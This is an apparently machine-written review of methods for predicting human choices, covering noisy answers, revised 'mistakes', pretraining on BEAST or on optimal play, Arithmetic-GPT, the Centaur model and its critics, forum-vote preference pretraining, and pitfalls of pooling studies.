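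Unstable answers limit how accurate any model can be. If someone makes their usual choice 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that choice will be wrong 14% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this limit might keep adding complexity to a model that has already reached it. Repeating even a few questions a week later would reveal the limit and take less time than ten full sessions, which only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the larger study completed.

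How a researcher should treat changes in a person's choices depends on their cause. A person who is indifferent between two patients may choose A one day and B the next without changing their mind. A behaviour model that gives each choice a probability near 50% describes this person correctly. People building a hospital system would need to know whether that 50% reflects indifference or doubt, because the outcome matters to the patients.

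People sometimes change their answer for a good reason. In the experiment with human volunteers, participants faced the same decision twice, and about a third switched, mainly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn says that the first decision revealed nothing about the second. This is consistent with the amount of switching, since if 79% of people choose the more popular option each time and their two choices are unrelated, about a third will switch. A model given only the number of people in each position would treat the switching as noise. To predict it, the model would need training data that recorded who had already received a shock.

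### When people call their own choice a mistake

People would take back some of their inconsistent choices. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under the independence rule of expected utility theory, this can't change which option is better. People often break this rule because certainty appeals to them.

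Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked whether people who break such rules stand by their choices. Participants first said which of six rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money at stake. They then chose between lotteries where they could break those rules. When their choices broke a rule, the researchers pointed this out and let them reconsider both the choices and the rule. The researchers ran the full experiment with 224 people in a laboratory and a shorter version with 500 people on Prolific.

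Many participants wanted to follow the rules and changed their lottery choices to fit them. In one breakdown in the online appendix, apparently of 110 people, 60% endorsed all six rules. The list also included control rules to test whether people would agree to anything, and about 65% of the group endorsed none of these. In the online version, mistakes were related to how long people took and to their scores on tests of reasoning.

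People may revise a choice even if it was not a mistake. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that people may break a rule intentionally and consider it rational to do so. It also describes the usual experiments as involving some "education" or "preaching". A participant who has just endorsed a rule and then sees that they broke it may change the choice to look consistent. Choices can also conflict by chance. Someone who is nearly indifferent, and picks the safer option 60% of the time in both pairs above, will make mismatched choices 48% of the time even if certainty has no special appeal to them.

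A researcher could test whether participants feel pressure to revise their choices by asking some of them to reconsider choices that broke no rule. If they revised these nearly as often as choices that did break a rule, being asked to reconsider would explain most of the changes. Having everyone make the same choices again a week later, without mentioning the rules, would show whether the revisions last.

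### Whether to keep the mistakes

The training data for a behaviour model should keep people's original choices, including the ones they later regret. Suppose 40 of 100 people break the independence rule, and half of them revise their choices after an explanation. A model trained on the revised choices would predict that 20% of people break the rule. But the next 100 people will not have heard the explanation, so about 40 will break the rule. The same applies to the drivers who hit five pedestrians when the other side was clear. A driverless car sharing the road with them has to predict what they will do, regardless of what they intend.

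There is a good case for training a preference model on the revised choices. An assistant that manages someone's savings should not copy a choice that the person would withdraw after a minute's thought. Using revised choices is also less paternalistic than deleting every choice that breaks a rule, because the correction comes from the person rather than from a researcher's theory of what is rational.

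One argument against relying on revised choices is that a person can be wrong about the rule as easily as about the choice. Someone may accept the independence rule in the abstract but find, when real money is involved, that they care about certainty more than they realised. In that case, their first choice is better evidence of what they want. People also revise their choices in an unusual situation, just after an experimenter has explained a principle, and a different explanation might have led to a different revision.

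Treating the revision as closer to the person's real wishes is also a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This assumption is more plausible when the person gives the same answer a week later, can explain why, and had an equal opportunity to drop the rule instead.

Researchers can collect data before settling which choices count as mistakes. They can store each participant's first choice, revised choice and any rule the participant dropped. They can then train the behaviour model on first choices, and compare a preference model trained on first choices with one trained on revised choices. The disagreement about mistakes matters in practice only when the two preference models recommend different actions, and an assistant could then ask the person before acting.

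## Pretraining on theory or optimal play, then fine-tuning on human data

A neural network makes predictions using thousands of adjustable numbers called weights, which researchers usually set at random before training. The untrained network gives every option roughly the same probability, such as 50% for each of two gambles. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that starting with random weights amounts to assuming that people act at random until the data show otherwise.

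The assumption does little harm when data are plentiful, but when they are scarce, the network needs much of the data just to learn that people usually prefer $10 to $5, which leaves little for subtler patterns. Pretraining provides a better starting point. Suppose 80% of people choose gamble A. Before training on any human choices, a network that starts from a theory's prediction of 73% has a squared error of 0.005, while one that starts at 50% has an error of 0.09.

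### Training a network to imitate a theory

Bourgin and colleagues pretrained a network on the predictions of BEAST, whose name stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. BEAST predicts that a person will choose gamble A over gamble B if

(estimate of A − estimate of B) + (simulations of A − simulations of B) + error > 0

The estimates are the person's best guesses at each gamble's average payoff. The simulations are outcomes the person imagines, and they reflect four tendencies: assuming the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, noticing whether an outcome is a gain or a loss rather than how large it is, and avoiding immediate regret. The error is a random number drawn from a bell curve.

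In the 50/50 gamble between winning and losing $100, the average payoff is $0, the same as the certain alternative. Three of the four tendencies favour neither option. The fourth, assuming the worst, favours refusing the gamble because losing $100 is worse than getting $0. BEAST therefore predicts that most people will refuse, without assuming that losses count twice as much as gains.

Bourgin and colleagues transferred BEAST's predictions to a network in four steps:

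1. They generated about 100,000 problems with the rules used for a 2015 choice-prediction competition, leaving out the competition's own problems.
2. They used BEAST to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble, which required no new participants.
3. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions from 12 numbers describing the problem.
4. They continued training the network on real human choices, with a learning rate of one millionth.

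The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the weights. It was a thousand times higher in step 3 than in step 4. If it had stayed that high in step 4, the network might have lost what it had learned from BEAST before it learned much from the small human dataset, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The table gives the results on the 2015 competition's test problems. The last column is the square root of the MSE, in percentage points.

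| Model | MSE × 100 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on the human choices | 7.39 | 27 |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 10 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 9 |
| Combination of models, one with BEAST's prediction as an input | 0.70 | 8 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.53 | 7 |

The network without pretraining had learned almost nothing. If choice rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a model that always predicted 50% would score 8.3. On the 2018 competition, the pretrained network scored 0.48, compared with 0.57 for the winner and 0.70 for an updated BEAST.

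These scores may make the network look somewhat better than it is. The test sets were small, and Bourgin and colleagues chose the network's design from about 20,000 settings, partly by how well it performed on the datasets in the paper. BEAST's parameters also come from human choices, so pretraining on its predictions partly reuses older human data.

### How many human choices replace the theory

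Bourgin and colleagues then measured how the benefit of pretraining changes with the amount of human data. They set aside a fifth of choices13k for testing and trained networks on different shares of the rest, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on BEAST's predictions. With 1% of the training data, the MSE was 0.039 for the randomly initialized networks and 0.016 for the pretrained ones. With all of it, the MSE was 0.00947 and 0.00945, respectively.

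| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in MSE from starting with BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

A researcher with 100 problems can therefore cut the error by more than half by pretraining on BEAST, while one with 5,000 gains very little. Based on the earlier estimates for choices13k, 5,000 problems would cost about $12,000 in base pay and bonuses. Pretraining on an existing theory takes little enough effort to be worthwhile either way, and it also shortened training on the full dataset. But developing a new theory just to improve predictions makes sense mainly when researchers can't collect choices on a few thousand problems, as is often the case in simulators.

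The curve probably shows pretraining on BEAST at its best, because the choices13k problems came from the same 100,000 that Bourgin and colleagues had used for pretraining. The network had therefore already been trained on BEAST's predictions for the test problems, though not on the human answers to them. A researcher's own problems may be less similar to those used in pretraining.

A researcher interested in only one gamble needs much less human data to replace the theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* rates a model by how many people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. For BEAST, that number was about 15 on gambles without feedback, so asking a few dozen people would be enough.

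### When the theory is a poor match

The same paper compared BEAST with older theories on 48 test problems. BEAST had an MSE of 0.0100, and the better of two versions of cumulative prospect theory had 0.0198. The researchers then gave each theory's predictions to a machine-learning model as an extra input. This reduced the error for every theory, but BEAST's was still much lower, at 0.0092 compared with 0.0190. BEAST had the advantage of more training data, including choices made after feedback.

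Using a theory as an input is safer than pretraining on it. According to the paper, BEAST's predictions would be just as useful as an input to this kind of model if they were all reversed, because the model could learn to undo the reversal. But a network pretrained on reversed predictions would start further from the truth than one with random weights.

Pretraining on BEAST did not help predict people's choices between gambles described in words. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) used 1,000 questions, each answered by about 31 people on Prolific. A language model had described the gambles without giving amounts or odds. In one description, an option "may seem appealing for its consistency" but couldn't offer surprisingly high rewards.

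They fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 900 of the choices and tested it on the other 100. Its MSE was 0.0121 with no extra training data, 0.0123 after adding 20,000 numerical gambles with BEAST's predictions, and 0.0110 after adding 935 numerical problems with real human answers. With only 100 test questions, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that training on BEAST's predictions helped. BEAST calculates its predictions from amounts and odds that these participants never saw. On numerical gambles, a model that combined BEAST with machine learning still predicted better than a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

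A model can also learn a theory's way of choosing along with its predictions. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded a language model for predicting choice rates accurately and studied the reasoning it wrote out. When the choices came from a program that maximises average payoff instead of from people, the reasoning came to consist mostly of average payoff calculations. A researcher who pretrains on a theory should therefore test the final model on problems where the theory is known to fail.

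### Starting from optimal play

No theory like BEAST predicts how people move around a kitchen in *Overcooked*. Yang and colleagues started from optimal play instead, reasoning that people are usually closer to optimal than to random. Having already learned to make soup, the model only has to learn from human data how people fall short of optimal play.

They used the version of the game built by Carroll and colleagues. They trained an agent by self-play in about 1.5 million randomly generated kitchens, then copied its weights into a new network and trained it by behaviour cloning on recordings from other kitchens. They tested this network in five kitchens, ranging from easy to hard, that were not in the recordings.

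However, the recordings came from a program that simulates a person. It plans each job efficiently but has a 50% chance of waiting at each step, a rate the researchers set from recordings of real players. They used the program to generate 40 games of 400 steps, each in a different kitchen, for cloning.

A clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup in any of the five test kitchens when it played with a copy of itself. Clones pretrained on optimal play completed deliveries, and their scores were much closer to the simulated person's. Carroll and colleagues' clones had worked without this pretraining, but each played in only one kitchen and used a short list of hand-made features, whereas Yang and colleagues' network had to interpret a full map of any kitchen.

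Starting from optimal play did not improve predictions of the next action. The average loss in the test kitchens was 1.60 from random weights, 1.70 from optimal play, and 1.61 from optimal play when only the last layer of the network could change. The clone trained from random weights kept its loss down by giving too high a probability to waiting, the most common action, which made it useless at the cooking task.

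A calculation suggests that none of the clones predicted individual actions well. For someone who waits half the time, a model would have a loss of about 1.50 if it gave waiting a probability of 50% and the other five actions 10% each, whatever was happening in the kitchen. Researchers should therefore run a behaviour model in the simulator as well as measure its loss, and compare the loss with that of a model based only on how common each action is.

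Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to work with the different clones, then paired each assistant with the simulated person. Assistants trained with optimal-start clones scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. Assistants trained with the randomly started clone did worse than agents trained by self-play, which uses no model of people.

The test favours pretraining on optimal play because the simulated person is an efficient planner who pauses. Two other simulated people, who also made mistakes in moving and in choosing jobs, gave similar results in preliminary tests. But neither adapts to a partner the way real players do, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

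*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* describes the trade-off behind this approach. Imitation needs a lot of human data from the situations of interest. A model that assumes people are optimal apart from random noise can predict behaviour in new situations with little data, provided people are close to optimal. Starting from optimal play and then imitating people is a compromise between the two.

### Learning people's errors where the goal is known

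The methods so far predict what people will do. To infer what people want, a researcher can first study their errors in tasks where the goal is known. Shah and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Their simulated people included an optimal planner and five biased ones, such as one that looked only a few steps ahead and one that underestimated the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version that sometimes made worse moves at random.

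Shah and colleagues trained a network to predict a person's moves from the maze and the value of each square. In 7,000 mazes they gave the network the true values, so it could learn how the person plans. They then fixed its weights and, in another 1,000 mazes, adjusted the values until the predicted moves matched the person's. They scored these inferred values by calculating the best moves for them and measuring how much of the maximum true reward those moves earned.

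| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn errors from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Start from optimal planning, then learn errors and rewards together | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learn errors and rewards together from random weights | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume people are optimal apart from noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assume people are optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
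| Assume people are optimal, with exact planning instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning from known rewards had the highest average. It did better than assuming optimality when people's choices were noisy, and equally well when they weren't. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who still reaches the best square reveals where it is, and that knowing its location is nearly enough to do well in these mazes.

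Starting the network from optimal planning instead of random weights raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%. When neither a person's goals nor their errors are known, the sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann described makes the goals indistinguishable from their opposite. Starting from optimal planning makes the sensible explanation the one closest to where training begins.

For an optimal person, exact planning earned 98.1% of the maximum, while planning with a network earned 86.9%. But exact planning did badly with noisy people, so its average was lower than the network's. The comparison did not include an exact method that allows for noise, which might beat both.

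Collecting enough data from real people would be hard. The 7,000 training examples recorded what the simulated person would do from every square, while a participant's run shows only one path. The method also assumes that people make the same errors in the new tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

Knowing someone's errors can sometimes reveal more about their goals than perfect behaviour would. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

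### Starting from arithmetic

BEAST contains specific claims about human biases. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) started from a model with no such claims built in. They trained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. These are the calculations someone would need to find a gamble's average payoff, or the present value of money that arrives later. The training data contained no ordinary text or human choices.

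In one version, the numbers in the equations were spread evenly. In another, their frequencies resembled those in everyday life, with probabilities based on English phrases and amounts based on payments from UK bank accounts. Zhu and colleagues then froze the model's weights and gave it each choice written as arithmetic. They recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses internally to represent an input, and fitted a regression to predict human choice rates from them.

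The table shows how much of the variation in choice rates each model explained on problems left out of the regression. The first column covers choices13k problems without feedback. The second covers choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later.

| Model | Risky choices | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with everyday numbers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic with evenly spread numbers | 56.4% | 81.5% |
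| Everyday numbers, but corrupted answers | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| No pretraining | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3, a general language model, given text | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

Correct arithmetic clearly helped, since the model did much worse when the researchers randomised the signs of the answers. Training on 10,000 equations gave the same 57.7% for risky choices as training on a million. However, the regression explained a third of the variation in risky choices even with an untrained model, so pretraining doesn't account for all of the model's performance.

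Arithmetic-GPT explains more of the variation in risky choices than prospect theory does, but its advantage may be nearer 6 percentage points than 19. When Zhu and colleagues fitted and tested on the same problems, Arithmetic-GPT explained 70.8% of the variation and prospect theory 51.5%. But the regression behind Arithmetic-GPT's figure had 960 inputs, enough to fit some chance patterns, and the figure fell to 57.7% on new problems. Prospect theory's figure would probably fall much less, because it has few parameters.

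Zhu and colleagues also found that the model trained on everyday numbers represented amounts and probabilities with distortions like those in prospect theory. For example, its curve was steeper for losses than for gains. They suggest that some human biases could come from errors in calculation. This is possible, but the distortions seem to contribute little to the predictions, because the model trained on evenly spread numbers showed fewer of them and predicted risky choices almost as well.

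The comparison may also understate what a general language model can offer, because Zhu and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that this extra training makes models match human behaviour less well, and they fine-tuned only base models, which have not had it. A researcher who starts from a language model should therefore try the base version first.

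### What each starting point assumes

| Starting point | Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | People act at random until the data show otherwise | With little data, the model fails at basic parts of the task |
| Psychological theory | People choose roughly as the theory predicts | The model repeats the theory's mistakes wherever human data are sparse |
| Optimal play | People are closer to optimal than to random | The model is too skilled in situations nobody recorded |
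| Errors learned from known rewards | People pursue the score and make the same errors in other tasks | The model mistakes a different goal for an error, then misjudges what people want elsewhere |
| Arithmetic | Choices depend mainly on calculating value | Pretraining helps little when people have nothing to calculate |

Fine-tuning corrects a bad assumption from pretraining only where human data contradict it. For example, if no recording shows a player blocking a doorway, a clone that started from optimal play may handle the blockage like an expert. An assistant trained with that clone would rely on a skill that its human partner lacks. The clone's average error on ordinary test problems could still be low, because such situations are rare.

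The known-rewards method can lead to wrong inferences about people's goals even when its predictions are accurate. Suppose participants hurry through a paid maze because they want to finish early. A model that assumes the score is their only goal will learn that they plan badly. If they later take a short route because they prefer it, the model may infer that they wanted something further away and gave up too soon.

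*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) recommends continually checking simulated behaviour from any model against human data kept out of training. To test whether pretraining helps, a researcher can train a second network from random weights on the same human data and compare the two on new human choices. Repeating the comparison with a quarter and half of the data shows whether the benefit disappears as the amount of data grows, as it did on choices13k. If the network trained from random weights does better, the researcher can use it instead, or raise the learning rate when fine-tuning the pretrained network so that the human data can override what it learned in pretraining.

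## Pretraining on pooled human data

Most tasks have neither a good psychological theory, as gambling does, nor a way to calculate optimal play, as some games do. For these tasks, a researcher can instead pretrain a model on people's answers pooled from many earlier studies, then use it on a new task as is or fine-tune it on a little new data. This works only if some habits, such as repeating a choice that was just rewarded, carry over between experiments.

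The best-known example is Centaur, a language model that the psychologist Marcel Binz and dozens of colleagues fine-tuned on Psych-101 and described in *Nature* in 2025.

### Turning experiments into text

Results from different experiments come in incompatible formats, so Centaur's developers rewrote each participant's session by hand as a transcript in plain English. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what the participant saw, chose and received on each trial, with markers around every human response. In a task about planting trees, for example, one entry describes a tree's leafiness and branchiness and records that the participant rejected it and got no points, and that accepting it would have earned 50.

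*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports pooling 10,681,650 choices from 60,092 participants in 160 experiments on subjects such as gambling, memory, category learning and planning. The developers used only experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be described in words without losing much information. This leaves out many tasks that depend on pictures or quick movements. The participants come disproportionately from Western, educated and rich populations.

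The developers started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights. They froze these weights and added small tables of new ones, called low-rank adapters, to each layer. An adapted layer calculates

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, W is its frozen weights, L₁ and L₂ are the new tables, and α sets how strongly the new tables affect the layer's output. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W holds 64 million numbers. With the developers' settings, L₁ and L₂ would hold 64,000 each.

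Training went through the data once and took about five days on a single graphics processor. The loss counted only the human responses, so Centaur learned to predict what participants chose rather than to write instructions. With longer training, the model overfitted, meaning it learned quirks of the training data that did not help on new data.

### New people and new tasks

The developers held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama, which was given the same transcripts, and with specialised psychological models such as prospect theory. The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the answer a participant chose, converted from the models' scores.

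| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar planning task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A slot-machine task with three machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of Psych-101 | 19% | 15% | None |

Fine-tuning improved predictions in every experiment. This consistency is better evidence than the paper's tiny p-values, because the tests that produced them treat almost a million responses as independent even though each person supplied many of them.

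Two of the comparisons make Centaur look better than it is. In the slot-machine test, the specialised model kept settings fitted to a two-machine task. The logic questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which offers five answers per question. If every response was a choice among five answers, assigning each answer a 20% probability would have predicted the responses slightly better than Centaur did.

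The developers report that Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The results table in an earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), shows the specialised model ahead in two, a slot-machine task and a test of grammar. In that version, the developers also tested Llama models that others had fine-tuned for reasoning or following instructions. None predicted people better than the original Llama, so Centaur's improvement came from the human data and not from fine-tuning as such.

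### How much comes from a person's earlier choices

Each transcript includes the participant's earlier choices, which can make the next one much easier to predict. On choices13k, participants faced each problem five times in a row, so a model could do well by predicting that they would repeat their last answer. Centaur typically gave the chosen gamble a probability of 65%, while prospect theory gave it 52%, barely better than guessing. However, the version of prospect theory tested had one set of parameters for everyone and could not use a person's earlier answers.

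When the developers gave Centaur each choice separately, without the rest of the session, it only matched the specialised models on choices13k and a task about delayed payments. Much of its lead on these two tasks therefore came from seeing the participants' earlier choices. Using those choices is a legitimate way to predict someone whose record is available, but it doesn't help with a person's first choice.

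Critics went further and asked whether Centaur uses information about the task at all. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, kept only the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it had only the choices. They concluded that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns.

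The false command is weak evidence for that conclusion. The rest of the transcript showed a participant who had not been answering J every time, so a good model would predict that they would carry on as before. Centaur was also trained to predict people's behaviour rather than to obey commands. A stronger test would give two groups of people different instructions for the same task and check whether the model predicts the difference in their behaviour.

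Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of the information they had removed. Oh and Gobet reached a similar conclusion with models they trained on the same data. They replaced the details of what participants saw and the results of their choices with generic text, but left the choices in place. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and it pushed predictions below chance. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered transcripts were unlike anything in the training data. But a model that only continued patterns in past choices should have done much better.

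### Playing a whole session

A model can predict each next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it has to make all the choices itself. Suppose someone picks the left slot machine 55 times and then, after it stops paying, picks the right one 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but it would never switch machines if it played on its own.

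*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur this way by feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In one task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. People usually change machines within several trials of a swap. Centaur changed only weakly on average, and in some runs it never changed. Llama switched more like a person, although it had been worse at predicting the next choice. The choices both models had to predict in this task came from a simple learning program, not people.

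The other tests used human data. In the horizon task, people try the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this effect. In a card-sorting test absent from Psych-101, players must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did on this test.

Centaur's developers had reported more favourable results for the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, while people earned 52.8, and it explored unfamiliar machines about as much as people did. The two results are compatible, because a player can earn a normal total without improving over the session the way people do. Researchers should therefore compare how simulated and real sessions progress, as well as their final scores. This matters most when a model is meant to stand in for a human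 partner, because it has to act without a real person's choices to follow.

### Prediction without explanation

Some psychologists object to Centaur even as a predictor of choices, because nothing in the model limits it to human abilities. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. A press report quoted in the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025) says that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven.

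Yet Centaur predicted new participants in a digit-memory experiment better than the specialised model did. Memory tests usually stop soon after a participant starts to fail, so the training data probably contained no lists close to 256 digits long. Before using such a model outside the range of its data, a researcher should check it on a few cases where the human limit is well known.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even without these failures, predicting behaviour successfully would not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could fit almost any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers by different processes, so matching people's answers is not evidence of human-like thought.

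These arguments count against calling Centaur a theory of the mind, as its developers hoped it might become. They matter less if the goal is only to predict what people will choose. A predictor can also help researchers find an explanation. The developers showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The developers replaced the rule with a weighted mix of the two strategies. Researchers can interpret the new rule, which fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

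The developers' next paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), includes a new test of whether Centaur works beyond its training data, though it doesn't answer the critics point by point. On tasks Centaur had not trained on, it predicted people better than Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that Centaur's training carries over to new tasks, but the test is again one of predicting the next choice, so it doesn't address the failures that Namazova and colleagues found.

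### Larger collections and smaller models

That paper introduced Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The dataset covers more kinds of experiment and more countries, and often records a participant's age, nationality and answers to questionnaires.

Adding experiments of new kinds seems more useful than adding people to old ones. Oh and Gobet trained models on subsets of Psych-101 ranging from a sixteenth of the data to all of it, with all 160 experiments in every subset. Each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. For their largest model, the last doubling raised the probability it typically assigned to the participant's choice by only about half a percentage point.

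Model size also mattered more on new experiments. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights all gave the chosen answer a typical probability of 58% to 60%. On 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data, the range was 36% to 45%. Only three of Oh and Gobet's 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which scored 42%. A small model is therefore enough to predict new participants in a known experiment, but researchers running a new experiment should start from the largest model they can fine-tune and check that fine-tuning on the pool helped.

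Other researchers have pooled social-science experiments, which usually ask each person only a few questions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. That is about seven responses per person, compared with 178 in Psych-101, so a model has much less of each person's history to use.

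They fine-tuned a model called Socrates on these responses. In studies left out of training, the distribution of its predicted answers was 26% closer to the human distribution than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. When they trained on some conditions of a study and tested on the others, the improvement was 71%. A researcher who has run some conditions of an experiment can therefore expect much better predictions for the rest than one starting a new study. These percentages are relative, so they don't show how close the predictions came to the real answers.

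### Fine-tuning or asking a model to play a person

A cheaper alternative is to describe a participant to an ordinary language model and ask it to answer as that person would. Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201 by adding a short interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect on predictions of individual choices was practically zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It stayed small even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

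The transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices, though, which may be more informative than their age. The result doesn't rule out that a description helps when a model has no other information about someone. Binz and colleagues also note that earlier studies had some success with descriptions at the population level.

The type of language model made more difference. Training base models to be assistants made them worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. Over four generations of Qwen models, the decline has grown from 0.02 to 0.16. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, possibly because assistants learn to give correct answers where people make mistakes.

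Most researchers who simulate participants still use assistants because they are easy to prompt, but fine-tuning on human choices improves predictions. Centaur's improvement of 0.28 came from such training, as did Socrates's advantage over GPT-4o and Chiron's advantage over general-purpose models.

### Votes from public forums

Preference models can also learn from data that nobody was paid to produce, such as readers' votes on question-and-answer websites. A researcher can compare two answers to the same question and treat the one with more votes as preferred. The model trains on these comparisons first and then on a smaller set that people were paid to make.

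In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed an extra training stage called preference model pretraining. It used comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia edits to reduce the number of paid comparisons needed later, and it helped most when paid comparisons were scarce.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *WorldPM*, using about 15 million forum comparisons and models of up to 72 billion parameters. The preference model got steadily better at spotting deliberately misleading answers as data and model size increased. Larger models also improved on questions with a definite right answer, but there was no such trend on matters of taste. Forum votes may therefore be a better guide to general standards, such as accuracy, than to the tastes of a particular group of users.

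Votes are plentiful, but the researcher doesn't know who voted, why, or whether they read both answers. Suppose 1,000 people read the first answer to a question and 5% vote for it, while 200 people read a later answer and 10% vote for it. The first answer wins by 50 votes to 20, although readers were twice as likely to vote for the later one. Pairing only answers posted at about the same time reduces this problem. Some people vote for jokes or against unpopular opinions. A single active community can also supply much of the data.

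A researcher can check how well forum votes match the preferences of interest by showing paid participants a few hundred of the same pairs without the vote counts. If the participants often disagree with the votes in one community, the researcher can drop that community's data. Fine-tuning on paid comparisons can correct any remaining bias, but only if the comparisons include questions on which the forum and the intended users disagree.

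### What can go wrong when pooling studies

Payment and instructions vary between studies, and a transcript may leave them out, as the Psych-101 version of choices13k does with the bonus rule. Training on such transcripts can lead a model to reproduce an effect of payment as if it were a general fact about people. Transcripts should include the payment rule and note any instructions that the researchers shortened. Where participants in two studies answered the same question, comparing their answers shows whether it is safe to combine the data. If the answers differ, the cause could be the payment or the participants, and only a new experiment that varies one of them can determine which.

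Large studies can also dominate the pool. Choices13k supplies about a tenth of all the choices in Psych-101, roughly 16 times as many as the average experiment. Researchers can limit how much each study contributes, and should report scores averaged across experiments as well as across choices.

**Repeat participants** can appear in both the training and test data. Suppose 160 studies each recruited 375 people at random from the same 20,000 workers. Someone held out for testing in one study would have taken part in about three of the others on average, and most of those sessions would be in the training data. The test would then no longer measure how well the model predicts people it wasn't trained on, though the effect on its score may be small because the model is unlikely to recognise a person across different tasks.

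Researchers who still have the platform's worker IDs can scramble them the same way for every study, then put all of a person's sessions on the same side of the training-test split. Without the IDs, they can hold out whole studies, preferably from another platform or country.

A language model can look better at predicting human choices than it is if its original training text included an experiment's test questions or published results. Binz and colleagues checked Psych-101 for this with a method that detects memorised text by how quickly a passage becomes easy for the model to predict, and they found no sign of it. But they checked each transcript only up to the first human choice, and a model could have learned an experiment's result from an article without memorising the transcript.

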